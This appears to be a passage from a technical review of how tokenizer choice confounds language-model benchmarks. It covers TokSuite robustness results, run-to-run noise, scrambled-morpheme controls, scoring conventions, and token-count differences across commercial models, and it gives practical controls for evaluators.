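The tokenizer's average effect on ordinary benchmarks is modest. Lopardo and colleagues found a gap of 4.5 percentage points between the best and worst TokSuite models, averaged over the five languages. Scores varied much more on single benchmarks, ranging from 36% to 82% on a test of analogies. Because the average gap is so small, this larger one probably reflects something specific to the test rather than general ability.

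### Altered questions

TokSuite also includes a benchmark of about 5,000 items, designed to show where tokenizers matter. It starts from 40 easy English questions, such as "The capital of France is", with translations into the other four languages, and about 60 questions on arithmetic and science. Native speakers then wrote altered versions. They typed Turkish as it would come out on an English keyboard, added optional vowel marks to Farsi, and replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. The measure is

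relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 25%.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Text read in training | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 GB | 17% |
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 GB | 22% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 GB | 22% |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 438 GB | 22% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 GB | 22% |
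| mBERT | 110,000 | 446 GB | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 467 GB | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 GB | 25% |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 287 GB | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 GB | 26% |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 411 GB | 26% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 468 GB | 26% |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 471 GB | 26% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 GB | 27% |

TokenMonster comes first even though its developer built its small vocabulary from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps. Unlike many tokenizers, for example, it treats "hello" and "_hello" alike. A small change to a text can greatly alter how ordinary tokenizers split it. When a misplaced space turns the Turkish "gün sayısı" (day count) into "güns ayısı", Llama's tokenizer splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

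However, this measure makes weak models look better than they are, because a model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. TokenMonster's model answered 88% of the original English questions correctly, compared with 98% for Gemma 2's. The problem is clearer among the 20 released multilingual models the researchers tested. The smallest drop, 9%, was for a small XGLM model that answered only half of the original questions correctly.

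### Tokenizer effects and run-to-run noise

To see how much results vary by chance, Altıntaş and colleagues trained the model with Llama's tokenizer three times from different random starts. The table compares the range over these three runs with the range over the 14 tokenizers.

| Alteration | Average drop | Range over 14 tokenizers | Range over 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode styling, such as circled letters | 53% | 11% to 61% | 58% to 60% |
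| Optional accents and vowel marks | 44% | 33% to 55% | 44% to 56% |
| Foreign keyboard or Latin spelling | 31% | 23% to 36% | 29% to 31% |
| Scientific notation and diagrams | 28% | 10% to 43% | 26% to 37% |
| LaTeX formatting | 22% | 14% to 29% | 9% to 19% |
| Typos and other noise, not English | 21% | 18% to 25% | 24% to 29% |
| Typos and other noise, English | 15% | 10% to 19% | 9% to 14% |
| All alterations | 24% | 17% to 27% | 24% to 27% |

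The effect on Unicode styling is far too large to be noise. XGLM's tokenizer, which converts styled letters to plain ones before splitting the text, has a drop of 11%, compared with at least 51% for every other tokenizer. TokenMonster's overall lead also looks real.

The other 13 tokenizers are hard to tell apart. Their average drops span five points, while three runs with the same tokenizer span three. Fourteen runs that differed only by chance would typically spread about twice as widely as three, so chance alone could produce most of the ranking among these 13. Altıntaş and colleagues report that most differences are statistically significant, but their tests account for the choice of questions and not for variation between training runs.

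Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, reached a similar conclusion with a larger set of 46 tokenizers, 44 of them purpose-built with about 128,000 tokens each. Meister retrained the 1.27-billion-parameter models for five tokenizers three or four times and found a standard deviation of 0.0011 bits per byte between runs. The 20 best purpose-built tokenizers spanned 0.7116 to 0.7185 bits per byte, a range about six times the standard deviation. A bad tokenizer therefore stands out, but most neighbours in the ranking differ by less than one standard deviation, and on the programming test MBPP all of them do.

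In a later, larger release of these models, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the spread of scores across models was only 1.2 to 2.4 times the run-to-run noise on four benchmarks. If the spread and the noise are both standard deviations, noise accounts for 17% to 69% of the variance in scores (one divided by the square of each ratio).

Averages over languages can hide part of the effect. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. In all 31 languages, bits per byte varied more between tokenizers than between repeated runs. But the ranking of the tokenizers often differed between languages. The average agreement between two languages' rankings was 0.418, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so on average two rankings put about 71% of tokenizer pairs in the same order. Sixteen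 of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one language.

The choice of tokenizer mattered more in languages with less training text. Giving those languages a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer made results worse, raising their bits per byte. Meister offers an untested explanation for a similar result in TokEval, which is that the extra tokens may appear too rarely in the model's own training text for the model to learn them well.

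### What stays unequal

No experiment can change the tokenizer and keep everything else the same. TokSuite gives every model the same number of training tokens, but a ByT5 token is one byte and a Gemma 2 token averages between four and five bytes. The model with ByT5's tokenizer was therefore trained on 100 GB of text, and the one with Gemma 2's on 471 GB. If every model is given the same text instead, those with shorter tokens need more training steps, which can also improve a model.

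Altıntaş and colleagues prefer to train every model on the same number of tokens, both because developers usually plan training that way and because the team considers unequal training lengths a worse problem than unequal amounts of text. As a check, the team retrained four models on the text used to train the model with Llama's tokenizer. Training took 161,938 steps with Comma's tokenizer and 95,584 with Gemma 2's.

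| Tokenizer | Drop, same number of tokens | Drop, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 22% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 26% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 | 26% | 25% |

They conclude that the amount of text doesn't explain the differences in robustness. The results fit that conclusion, but they also show that the differences are unstable. Comma's lead disappeared, and Llama's drop changed by three points even though its tokenizer and number of steps stayed the same and its text was the same apart from some reordering.

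A larger vocabulary also makes the model larger, because every token needs its own vectors. The models in TokSuite range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. Models with larger vocabularies also tend to be trained on more text, so the benefits of model size and extra text are hard to separate. Lopardo and colleagues found that larger vocabularies went with better average scores, but the relation was statistically significant only in Italian. Vocabulary size can't explain all the differences in ranking, because the models with the XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 tokenizers are far apart in the overall ranking despite having vocabularies of almost the same size.

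Meister avoided most of this problem by keeping the vocabulary size constant. The models in the larger release that Schaeffer and Koyejo analyzed vary more, from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters and from 9.0 to 10.5 billion training tokens.

### Predicting performance from the tokenizer

If some measurable feature of a tokenizer predicted performance, developers could choose a tokenizer without training any models. Meister tested 14 such features. The best predictor of bits per byte was Rényi efficiency, which measures how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary. In the languages the models were trained on, its rank correlation with bits per byte was −0.80, so models whose tokenizers used their vocabulary more evenly tended to predict text better.

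Task scores were harder to predict, and one apparent predictor was misleading. A measure of how well a tokenizer groups digits in threes correlated at −0.51 with scores on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, which has little to do with digits. Meister traced the correlation to the algorithm used to build the tokenizers. Five tokenizers built with the Unigram algorithm never put two digits in one token and also happened to do well on BLiMP.

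Meister also used the features to predict results for tokenizers left out of the fitting. The predictions were good enough to rule out poor candidates but not to choose between close ones. Llama 3's tokenizer was predicted to rank first among 40, but the model using it came 21st in bits per byte.

Lopardo and colleagues ran the broadest test, covering 29 tokenizer features, 48 benchmarks, nine languages and 159 models. The models were those in TokSuite, 45 English models from an earlier study, and 100 single-language models they trained themselves. Within each set, the best and worst tokenizers differed by only a few points on average. No feature reliably predicted task performance. The strongest overall correlation with performance was 0.27, for the number of vocabulary tokens that begin with a space. After they accounted for model size, no feature explained more than an additional 1.5%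 of the variation, and combining two features hardly helped.

Their new feature, which measures whether tokens look like natural units of the language, shows how easily a single set of models can mislead. In TokSuite, it correlated with English performance at −0.85, more strongly than any earlier feature but in the opposite direction from what they had expected. They found no consistent relation in the models they had trained themselves. Many of the models in the study were small and scored close to chance on some tasks, but excluding those tasks didn't change the conclusion.

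The two studies are compatible because Meister's strong correlations are with bits per byte, which is only weakly related to task scores in these models.

### Scrambled controls

A new tokenizer usually changes several things at once. For example, a tokenizer that splits words into meaningful parts also changes how many tokens a word has and how consistently it splits related words. A scrambled control keeps the token counts but makes the parts meaningless. If it performs just as well, the meaning of the parts did not cause any improvement.

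Antall and Saha applied this to their Tagalog tokenizer, which splits "sumulat" into "sulat" and a token for "um". The scrambled version removes a different piece, such as "umu", and leaves "slat". It splits a given word the same way every time but chooses each word's split separately. Only one of the 25 possible combinations of splits for "sumulat" and the related form "sinulat" gives the two words a piece in common.

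They compared both versions against byte-pair encoding on translation, matching the number of tokens per character. The gains are in chrF++ points, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tokens per character | Gain with real parts | Gain with scrambled parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.319 | +0.84 | Not tested |
| 0.379 | +1.49 | +1.54 |
| 0.438 | +3.40 | +2.74 |

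In translation, the differences between real and scrambled parts are well within the variation between training runs, so the study found no sign that correct splits help. It couldn't have detected a small benefit, because the tokenizer found a marker such as "um" in only 1.6% of words, so scrambling left most of the text unchanged. The models were also tiny, with one to two million parameters, and translated poorly. On recognising names, real parts beat scrambled ones by 2.3 points at one level of splitting, about twice the run-to-run variation, but by only 0.3 at another.

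Amharic is a stronger test because far more of its words are affected. Its words are built around consonant roots, such as s-b-r in "säbbärä" (he broke) and "säbari" (breaker). Each character of the script combines a consonant with a vowel, so no ordinary token can contain just the root. In *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, Antall and Saha (2026) built a tokenizer with separate tokens for roots and vowel patterns. For the control, they gave each word a random root token and left its other tokens unchanged. They ran the experiment twice, with different code and different programs for finding roots. The table gives the differences in F1 points on recognising names.

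| Comparison | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled roots minus byte-pair encoding | +4.25 | −3.39 |
| Real roots minus scrambled roots | +4.86 | +4.65 |
| Real roots minus byte-pair encoding | +9.11 | +1.25 |

Real roots helped by nearly the same amount in both versions. Without the control, the roots would have appeared to add nine points in the first version and to give no clear benefit in the second. The effect of everything else about the tokenizer, including its larger number of tokens per word, changed between versions, and Antall and Saha did not find out why.

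The comparison also depended on which of a word's activations the model used to label it. When the first version used only the first token's activation, all three tokenizers with root tokens scored slightly below byte-pair encoding. When it averaged the activations of all the word's tokens, they scored 7 to 9 points above byte-pair encoding. In two larger multilingual models pretrained by other researchers, this choice changed the score by less than one point.

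Hausa had no scrambled control, because the researchers had no source of word roots for it. They tested only the effect of splitting words more finely, using byte-pair encoding with smaller vocabularies and adding unused token vectors to keep the parameter counts equal. In Hausa, finer splits always lowered the score, by up to 10.7 points. In Amharic, doubling the number of tokens per word raised the score by 7.7 points, but splitting further removed the gain. So a result about token counts in one language may not hold in another.

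### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether results carry over to a larger size by training models with six tokenizers at about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, mostly on English text. The rank correlations show how many of the 15 tokenizer pairs kept their order at the larger size.

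| Task | Rank correlation between sizes | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.87 | 14 of 15 |
| English multiple choice | 0.33 | 10 of 15 |
| English summarization | −0.07 | About half |

Only the translation result was statistically significant. In translation, the smaller model with the multilingual Aya 23 tokenizer beat the larger model with GPT-2's tokenizer. But the smaller Aya model had an advantage, because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens brought it to 566 million parameters, 68% more than the smallest model in its group. At the larger size, the difference was only 23%. The extra parameters from a large vocabulary should matter even less in a frontier model.

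Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with Llama's tokenizer at 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, and the average drops on altered questions were 26%, 26% and 22%. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than size or training does, but their results for released models don't support such a strong claim. The released Qwen 3 base models had drops of 11% to 17%, compared with 26% for the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer. That difference is about as large as the whole range between tokenizers in TokSuite. The released models' longer training and better data probably made up for much of the tokenizer's effect.

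None of the matched sets includes a frontier model. Frontier models are much larger, are trained on far more text, and often reason before they answer. Small differences on English tasks are unlikely to carry over to them, since those differences had already disappeared between 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Differences in languages that a vocabulary covers poorly are more likely to persist. Loss of information before the text reaches the model is the one effect that no amount of scale can remove. For example, XGLM's tokenizer turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so a model that uses it can't distinguish 10² from 102 by the characters alone.

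## How should evaluators control for the tokenizer?

Evaluators first need to decide whether they are testing the deployed system, including its tokenizer, or an ability apart from the tokenizer. For example, a model with XGLM's tokenizer receives 10² as 102. This is a real weakness if a school wants the model to mark physics homework, and a test for that purpose should count it. But a researcher who wants to know how well the network does arithmetic should write exponents some other way, because the changed number would distort the measurement.

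| Tokenizer effect | Question about the deployed system | Question about an ability |
|---|---|---|
| The test's prompt ends inside a token | Remove | Remove |
| The model miscounts letters inside its tokens | Keep | Also give the words letter by letter |
| One group's names split into more tokens | Keep, and report the overall gap | Compare names with equal token counts |
| Longer tokens fit more text into the model's input | Keep | Give every model the same text |

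The first row has "remove" in both columns because the evaluator's script, not the model, causes that problem. Code completion is an exception, since programmers do stop partway through a token. A test of a completion product should keep prompts that end mid-token and run them through whatever repair software the product uses.

The next table lists the controls in order. "Inferred" marks a step that follows from published experiments rather than from a published recommendation.

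| Stage | Control | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | State how each tokenizer splits the text that matters, such as numbers | *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* |
| Before the run | Test every join between prompt and answer | Inferred from a warning by Biderman and colleagues |
| Before the run | Tabulate token counts by group and answer option | Inferred |
| Before the run | Flag glitch tokens | Inferred |
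| Scoring | Score the space together with the answer letter | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
| Scoring | Repeat the scoring under a second convention | Inferred |
| Afterwards | Compare models within each kind of tokenization | *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* |
| Afterwards | Break results down by token count | Inferred |
| Afterwards | Break pooled results down by target-token type | Li and colleagues |

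### Checks before the run

These checks need the tokenizers but not the models, so they cost almost nothing.

1. Print the tokens of several complete items exactly as the model will receive them, including any chat markers. Lone spaces and oddly split labels are easy to spot this way.
2. For every answer option, check that encode(prompt) + encode(answer) = encode(prompt + answer), and count the failures for each model.
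3. Tabulate the number of tokens in each answer option, and in the names or words that differ between groups.
4. Search the questions and answers for each model's glitch tokens, and work out the most points they could cost.

Biderman and colleagues' library, lm-evaluation-harness, prevents most failures in step 2 by moving any space at the end of a prompt into the answer. This doesn't help when a prompt ends in punctuation or in the middle of a Chinese sentence. For those items, the evaluator can end the prompt earlier, where the two tokenizations agree, and score the text cut from the prompt as part of every answer.

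Evaluators can use the counts from step 3 to build a simple baseline that always picks the answer with the fewest tokens. On a test with four options, it should be right about 25% of the time. If it scores 35%, a model could gain points under the plain sum just by favouring short answers. Evaluators have to run the baseline for each tokenizer, because the option with the fewest tokens in one may not have the fewest in another.

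For studies that compare two bodies of text, Li and colleagues also recommend running their tokenizer-only screen and reporting the figures it uses.

### Choosing two scoring conventions

Before they see any scores, evaluators should choose a main scoring convention, which specifies where the space before the answer goes and how the score is adjusted for length. For lettered answers, they should score whichever token the tokenizer would produce, usually "_D". Changing the label's format doesn't necessarily stop the placement of the space from affecting the score. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the letters in parentheses, Llama 3.1 8B still scored 64.18% with the space attached and 62.07% without.

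The advice to rank models only on the score with the space attached is sensible. A stray space in the prompt is a known mistake, so a ranking that changes because of it is not necessarily unreliable. A run with the stray space is useful mainly for checking older published scores. To test whether a ranking is robust, evaluators should recompute it under a second convention that a careful evaluator could also have chosen, such as dividing the log-likelihood by the number of bytes instead of using the plain sum. This needs no new run if they have saved the log-likelihoods.

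If two models change order between reasonable conventions, evaluators should report that the test doesn't distinguish them. Otherwise, they should check whether the gap also holds among items with similar token counts. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* recommends a related comparison in arithmetic, between models that write numbers in the same way.

### An invented comparison

In this invented example, a general-knowledge test has 5,000 questions, each with four written answers. The published scores are 72.0% for model A and 70.0% for model B. The evaluation script ends every prompt with "Answer:" and a space, then picks the answer whose tokens have the highest total log-probability. An evaluator wants to know whether A actually knows more than B.

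Printing the tokens shows that A's tokenizer always keeps the space separate, while B's joins it to a following word but not to a following number. The join test therefore passes for A on every question, but for B it passes on the 2,000 questions with numerical answers and fails on the 3,000 with word answers. Picking the option with the fewest tokens scores 25% with A's tokenizer and 26% with B's, so a preference for short answers would help neither model much. Glitch tokens occur in 40 questions, or 0.8% of the test, which is too few to explain a two-point lead.

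The evaluator then moves the space from the prompt to the answer and scores both models again.

| Questions | A, space in prompt | A, space in answer | B, space in prompt | B, space in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical answers (2,000) | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Word answers (3,000) | 73.0% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 73.5% |
| All (5,000) | 72.0% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 72.1% |

A's lead disappears because B gets 105 more questions right, all of them among those that failed the join test. A's answers don't change because its tokens are the same in both versions and the space adds the same amount to all four options. B's numerical answers don't change for the same reason.

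The evaluator also divides the new scores by length in bytes, which gives A 72.6% and B 72.4%. The order changes again, but the gap stays tiny, so this test shows no clear difference in knowledge between the two models.

A significance test would not have caught the mistake. With 5,000 questions, a two-point lead is about 2.2 standard errors, enough to pass the usual threshold. Biderman and colleagues' library reports standard errors by default, but it estimates them by resampling the questions. They therefore measure how much the score depends on the choice of questions and don't account for the effect of where the script puts a space.

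### Controls for studies of a model's internals

Patching studies can use a metric that covers the whole answer, like the one Niu and colleagues used for charts. When prompts differ in length, their spans need to be aligned by role, as in the schemas of Haklay and colleagues. A probe needs to be compared with a baseline that uses only the tokens, because a token-based rule solved the Tagalog verb task perfectly without any model.

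For ablation studies, Li and colleagues recommend sorting the results by token type, then splitting any remaining effect by whether the model predicted the target correctly before ablation. They warn that whitespace can be part of the task in source code, markup and tables, so excluding it could remove something the study meant to measure.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* also recommends specifying how a model's tokenizer splits numbers in any claim about how that model represents them, because the representation may differ under another tokenizer.

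### What current frameworks do

Evaluators rarely write a scoring script from scratch, so a framework's defaults settle many of these choices for them. Biderman and colleagues follow an order of priority when they add a benchmark to their library:

1. Use the procedure that developers who train language models agree on.
2. Otherwise, use a clear official implementation.
3. Otherwise, use the procedure that evaluators agree on.
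4. If several are common, choose among them, with preference for those in papers by model developers.

This order makes new scores comparable with published ones, which matters when only the developer can run a model. But it puts common practice first, and a common procedure can still suit one tokenizer better than another.

Scores also depend on the evaluation framework. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of three implementations of MMLU: their own, the original code, and Stanford's HELM. The scores and the ranking of the models both differed widely. Because the implementations differed in several ways, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from tokenization.

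OLMES, a standard that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, specifies the prompts, the worked examples and the length adjustment for each task. It also puts a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the letter is the same token there as in the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no benefit from the added space in Llama 3.1 8B, though it does make the format consistent.

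OLMES scores each question both with lettered options and with written answers, and keeps the better result. This helps because the better format depends on the model. In results from Biderman and colleagues, switching from written answers to letters raised Mistral-7B's score on ARC Challenge from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. These differences are much larger than the usual effect of a space, so evaluators should settle the question format before the tokenizer.

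### When a limit counts tokens

Tests often limit reply length in tokens, and developers use tokens to state how much a model can read, how long it can reason and what it costs. The same number of tokens can mean very different amounts of text, depending on the tokenizer. *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a post by Playcode, which sells an AI website builder, compares token counts from July 2026 for one program file of 2,888 characters.

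| Tokenizer | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.x | 681 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 3.7 |
| Claude, older | 898 | 3.2 |
| Claude, newest at the time | 1,178 | 2.5 |

With a 1,000-token limit, a model using any of the first four tokenizers could write this whole file, but a model using the last one would have to stop after 85% of it, and the unfinished program would fail a coding test. Evaluators can avoid this by setting generous limits and reporting how many replies reached them. The ratios come from a single file and will differ for other code.

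The last two rows reflect a change that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic said the same input would produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. According to its documentation page *Token counting* (December 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and five related models use the same tokenizer, and their token counts are about 30% higher than those of models before Opus 4.7.

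The increase depends heavily on the language. *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) counted the tokens in three translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in a Python file.

| Text | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 42% |
| Declaration, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 33% |
| Declaration, Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1% |
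| Python file | 44,014 | 56,113 | 27% |

The Chinese version of the declaration needed 42% more tokens than the English version with the older tokenizer. The two versions need almost the same number with the newer tokenizer, but only because English now needs more tokens. Spanish still needs 42% more than English. Sonnet 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens at once. At these ratios, that is as much English as about 90,000 of the older tokens would hold, and almost as much Chinese as 128,000 of them would hold.

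Prices per token are just as hard to compare. Opus 4.7 cost the same per token as Opus 4.6, but in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville found that costs rose by 12% to 27%, except for short prompts, for customers who switched to it on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the price per token of Claude Opus 5.5 was 20% lower than that of Opus 5, but Anthropic said that typical work would cost about 40% less because the model needed fewer tokens.

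The best unit depends on the question:

| Question | What to count |
|---|---|
| How much text can a model read or write? | Bytes or characters, or translations of one text when comparing languages |
| Which model is cheaper for a job? | Cost per finished task |
| Which method needs less computation? | Tokens multiplied by the computation per token |
| What happens at a product's own limit? | Tokens |

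Developers sometimes compare models by cost. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding tasks at less than half the cost. Comparing by cost avoids the problem of unequal tokens, but prices can change while the model stays the same. Sonnet 5 had an introductory discount of a third until the end of August 2026, so a test run on it in August would have cost 50% more in September.

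Reasoning length is the hardest thing to control for. Each token a model writes gives it another step of computation, so a model with short tokens gets more steps per sentence. Giving two models the same token limit equalizes their steps but not the amount of text they can write, while the same character limit equalizes the text but not the steps. A fair report gives the number of tokens and characters along with the score.

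### What outsiders can't check in closed models

Many of these controls need next-token probabilities. When a commercial interface hides them, evaluators can't compare "D" with "_D", calculate bits per byte or sum the log-probabilities of a long answer. Some evaluators instead use a second model to extract the answer from generated text, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe as expensive and inconsistent, since results vary with the extracting model.

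Evaluators can see more of some tokenizers than of others. *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026) describes OpenAI's public tokenizer library, which anyone can use to see how the models it covers split a text. Anthropic's counting service returns only a total. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Token counting* describes this total as an estimate that may include tokens the company's system adds. Willison's counts probably include such tokens. Opus 4.7's totals were five or six tokens higher than Sonnet 5's for all four texts, although one text was about 17 times as long as another. A difference in how the tokenizers split text should have grown with length.

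An evaluator can still use totals to find which names take more tokens, though not where they split, by sending the same sentence with different names and subtracting the counts. The service is free and allows at least 5,000 requests a minute, so it could count all 5,748 names in An and Rudinger's list in under two minutes. Evaluators can also compare models that share a tokenizer. If Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 score differently on the same prompt, the cause can't be a change in how the prompt is tokenized.

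It is also harder to test closed models for whether changing how a prompt is split into tokens changes the answer. Sonnet 5, for example, no longer accepts a temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, so an evaluator has to run each version of the prompt many times to tell an effect of the split from chance.

### Three objections

Most of the checks are inexpensive. Those before the run need only a tokenizer, and sorting results by token type reuses predictions that the experiment has already collected, as Li and colleagues point out. With Biderman and colleagues' library, evaluators can save every answer for later analysis and try a test on a small sample first. Repeated runs of a commercial model are expensive, though, and Biderman and colleagues note that the cost of testing through commercial interfaces burdens independent researchers most. Training matched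 models to isolate the tokenizer costs far more, and few evaluators could do it.

**More scoring conventions give evaluators more chances to pick a flattering result.** Two ways of handling the space and three ways of adjusting for length give six scores. If two models were equally good and the six comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would show a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The real figure would be lower because the scores are correlated. Evaluators can remove most of the risk by naming their main convention in advance and publishing the scores under all the others.

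When evaluators use a single convention, developers can tune their models to it. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers trained their models to match the format of a public leaderboard, including the separator tokens in particular versions of the library. Testing with a second convention makes such tuning easier to notice.

If the question is about the deployed system, controlling for the tokenizer removes a real property of that system, so the uncontrolled score should come first. If the question is about an ability, neither score fully describes it. In Singh and Strouse's test, for example, GPT-3.5 added long numbers better with commas than with plain digits. The lower score describes what a user who typed plain digits would get. The higher score matters to a company whose software can add the commas before the question reaches the model.
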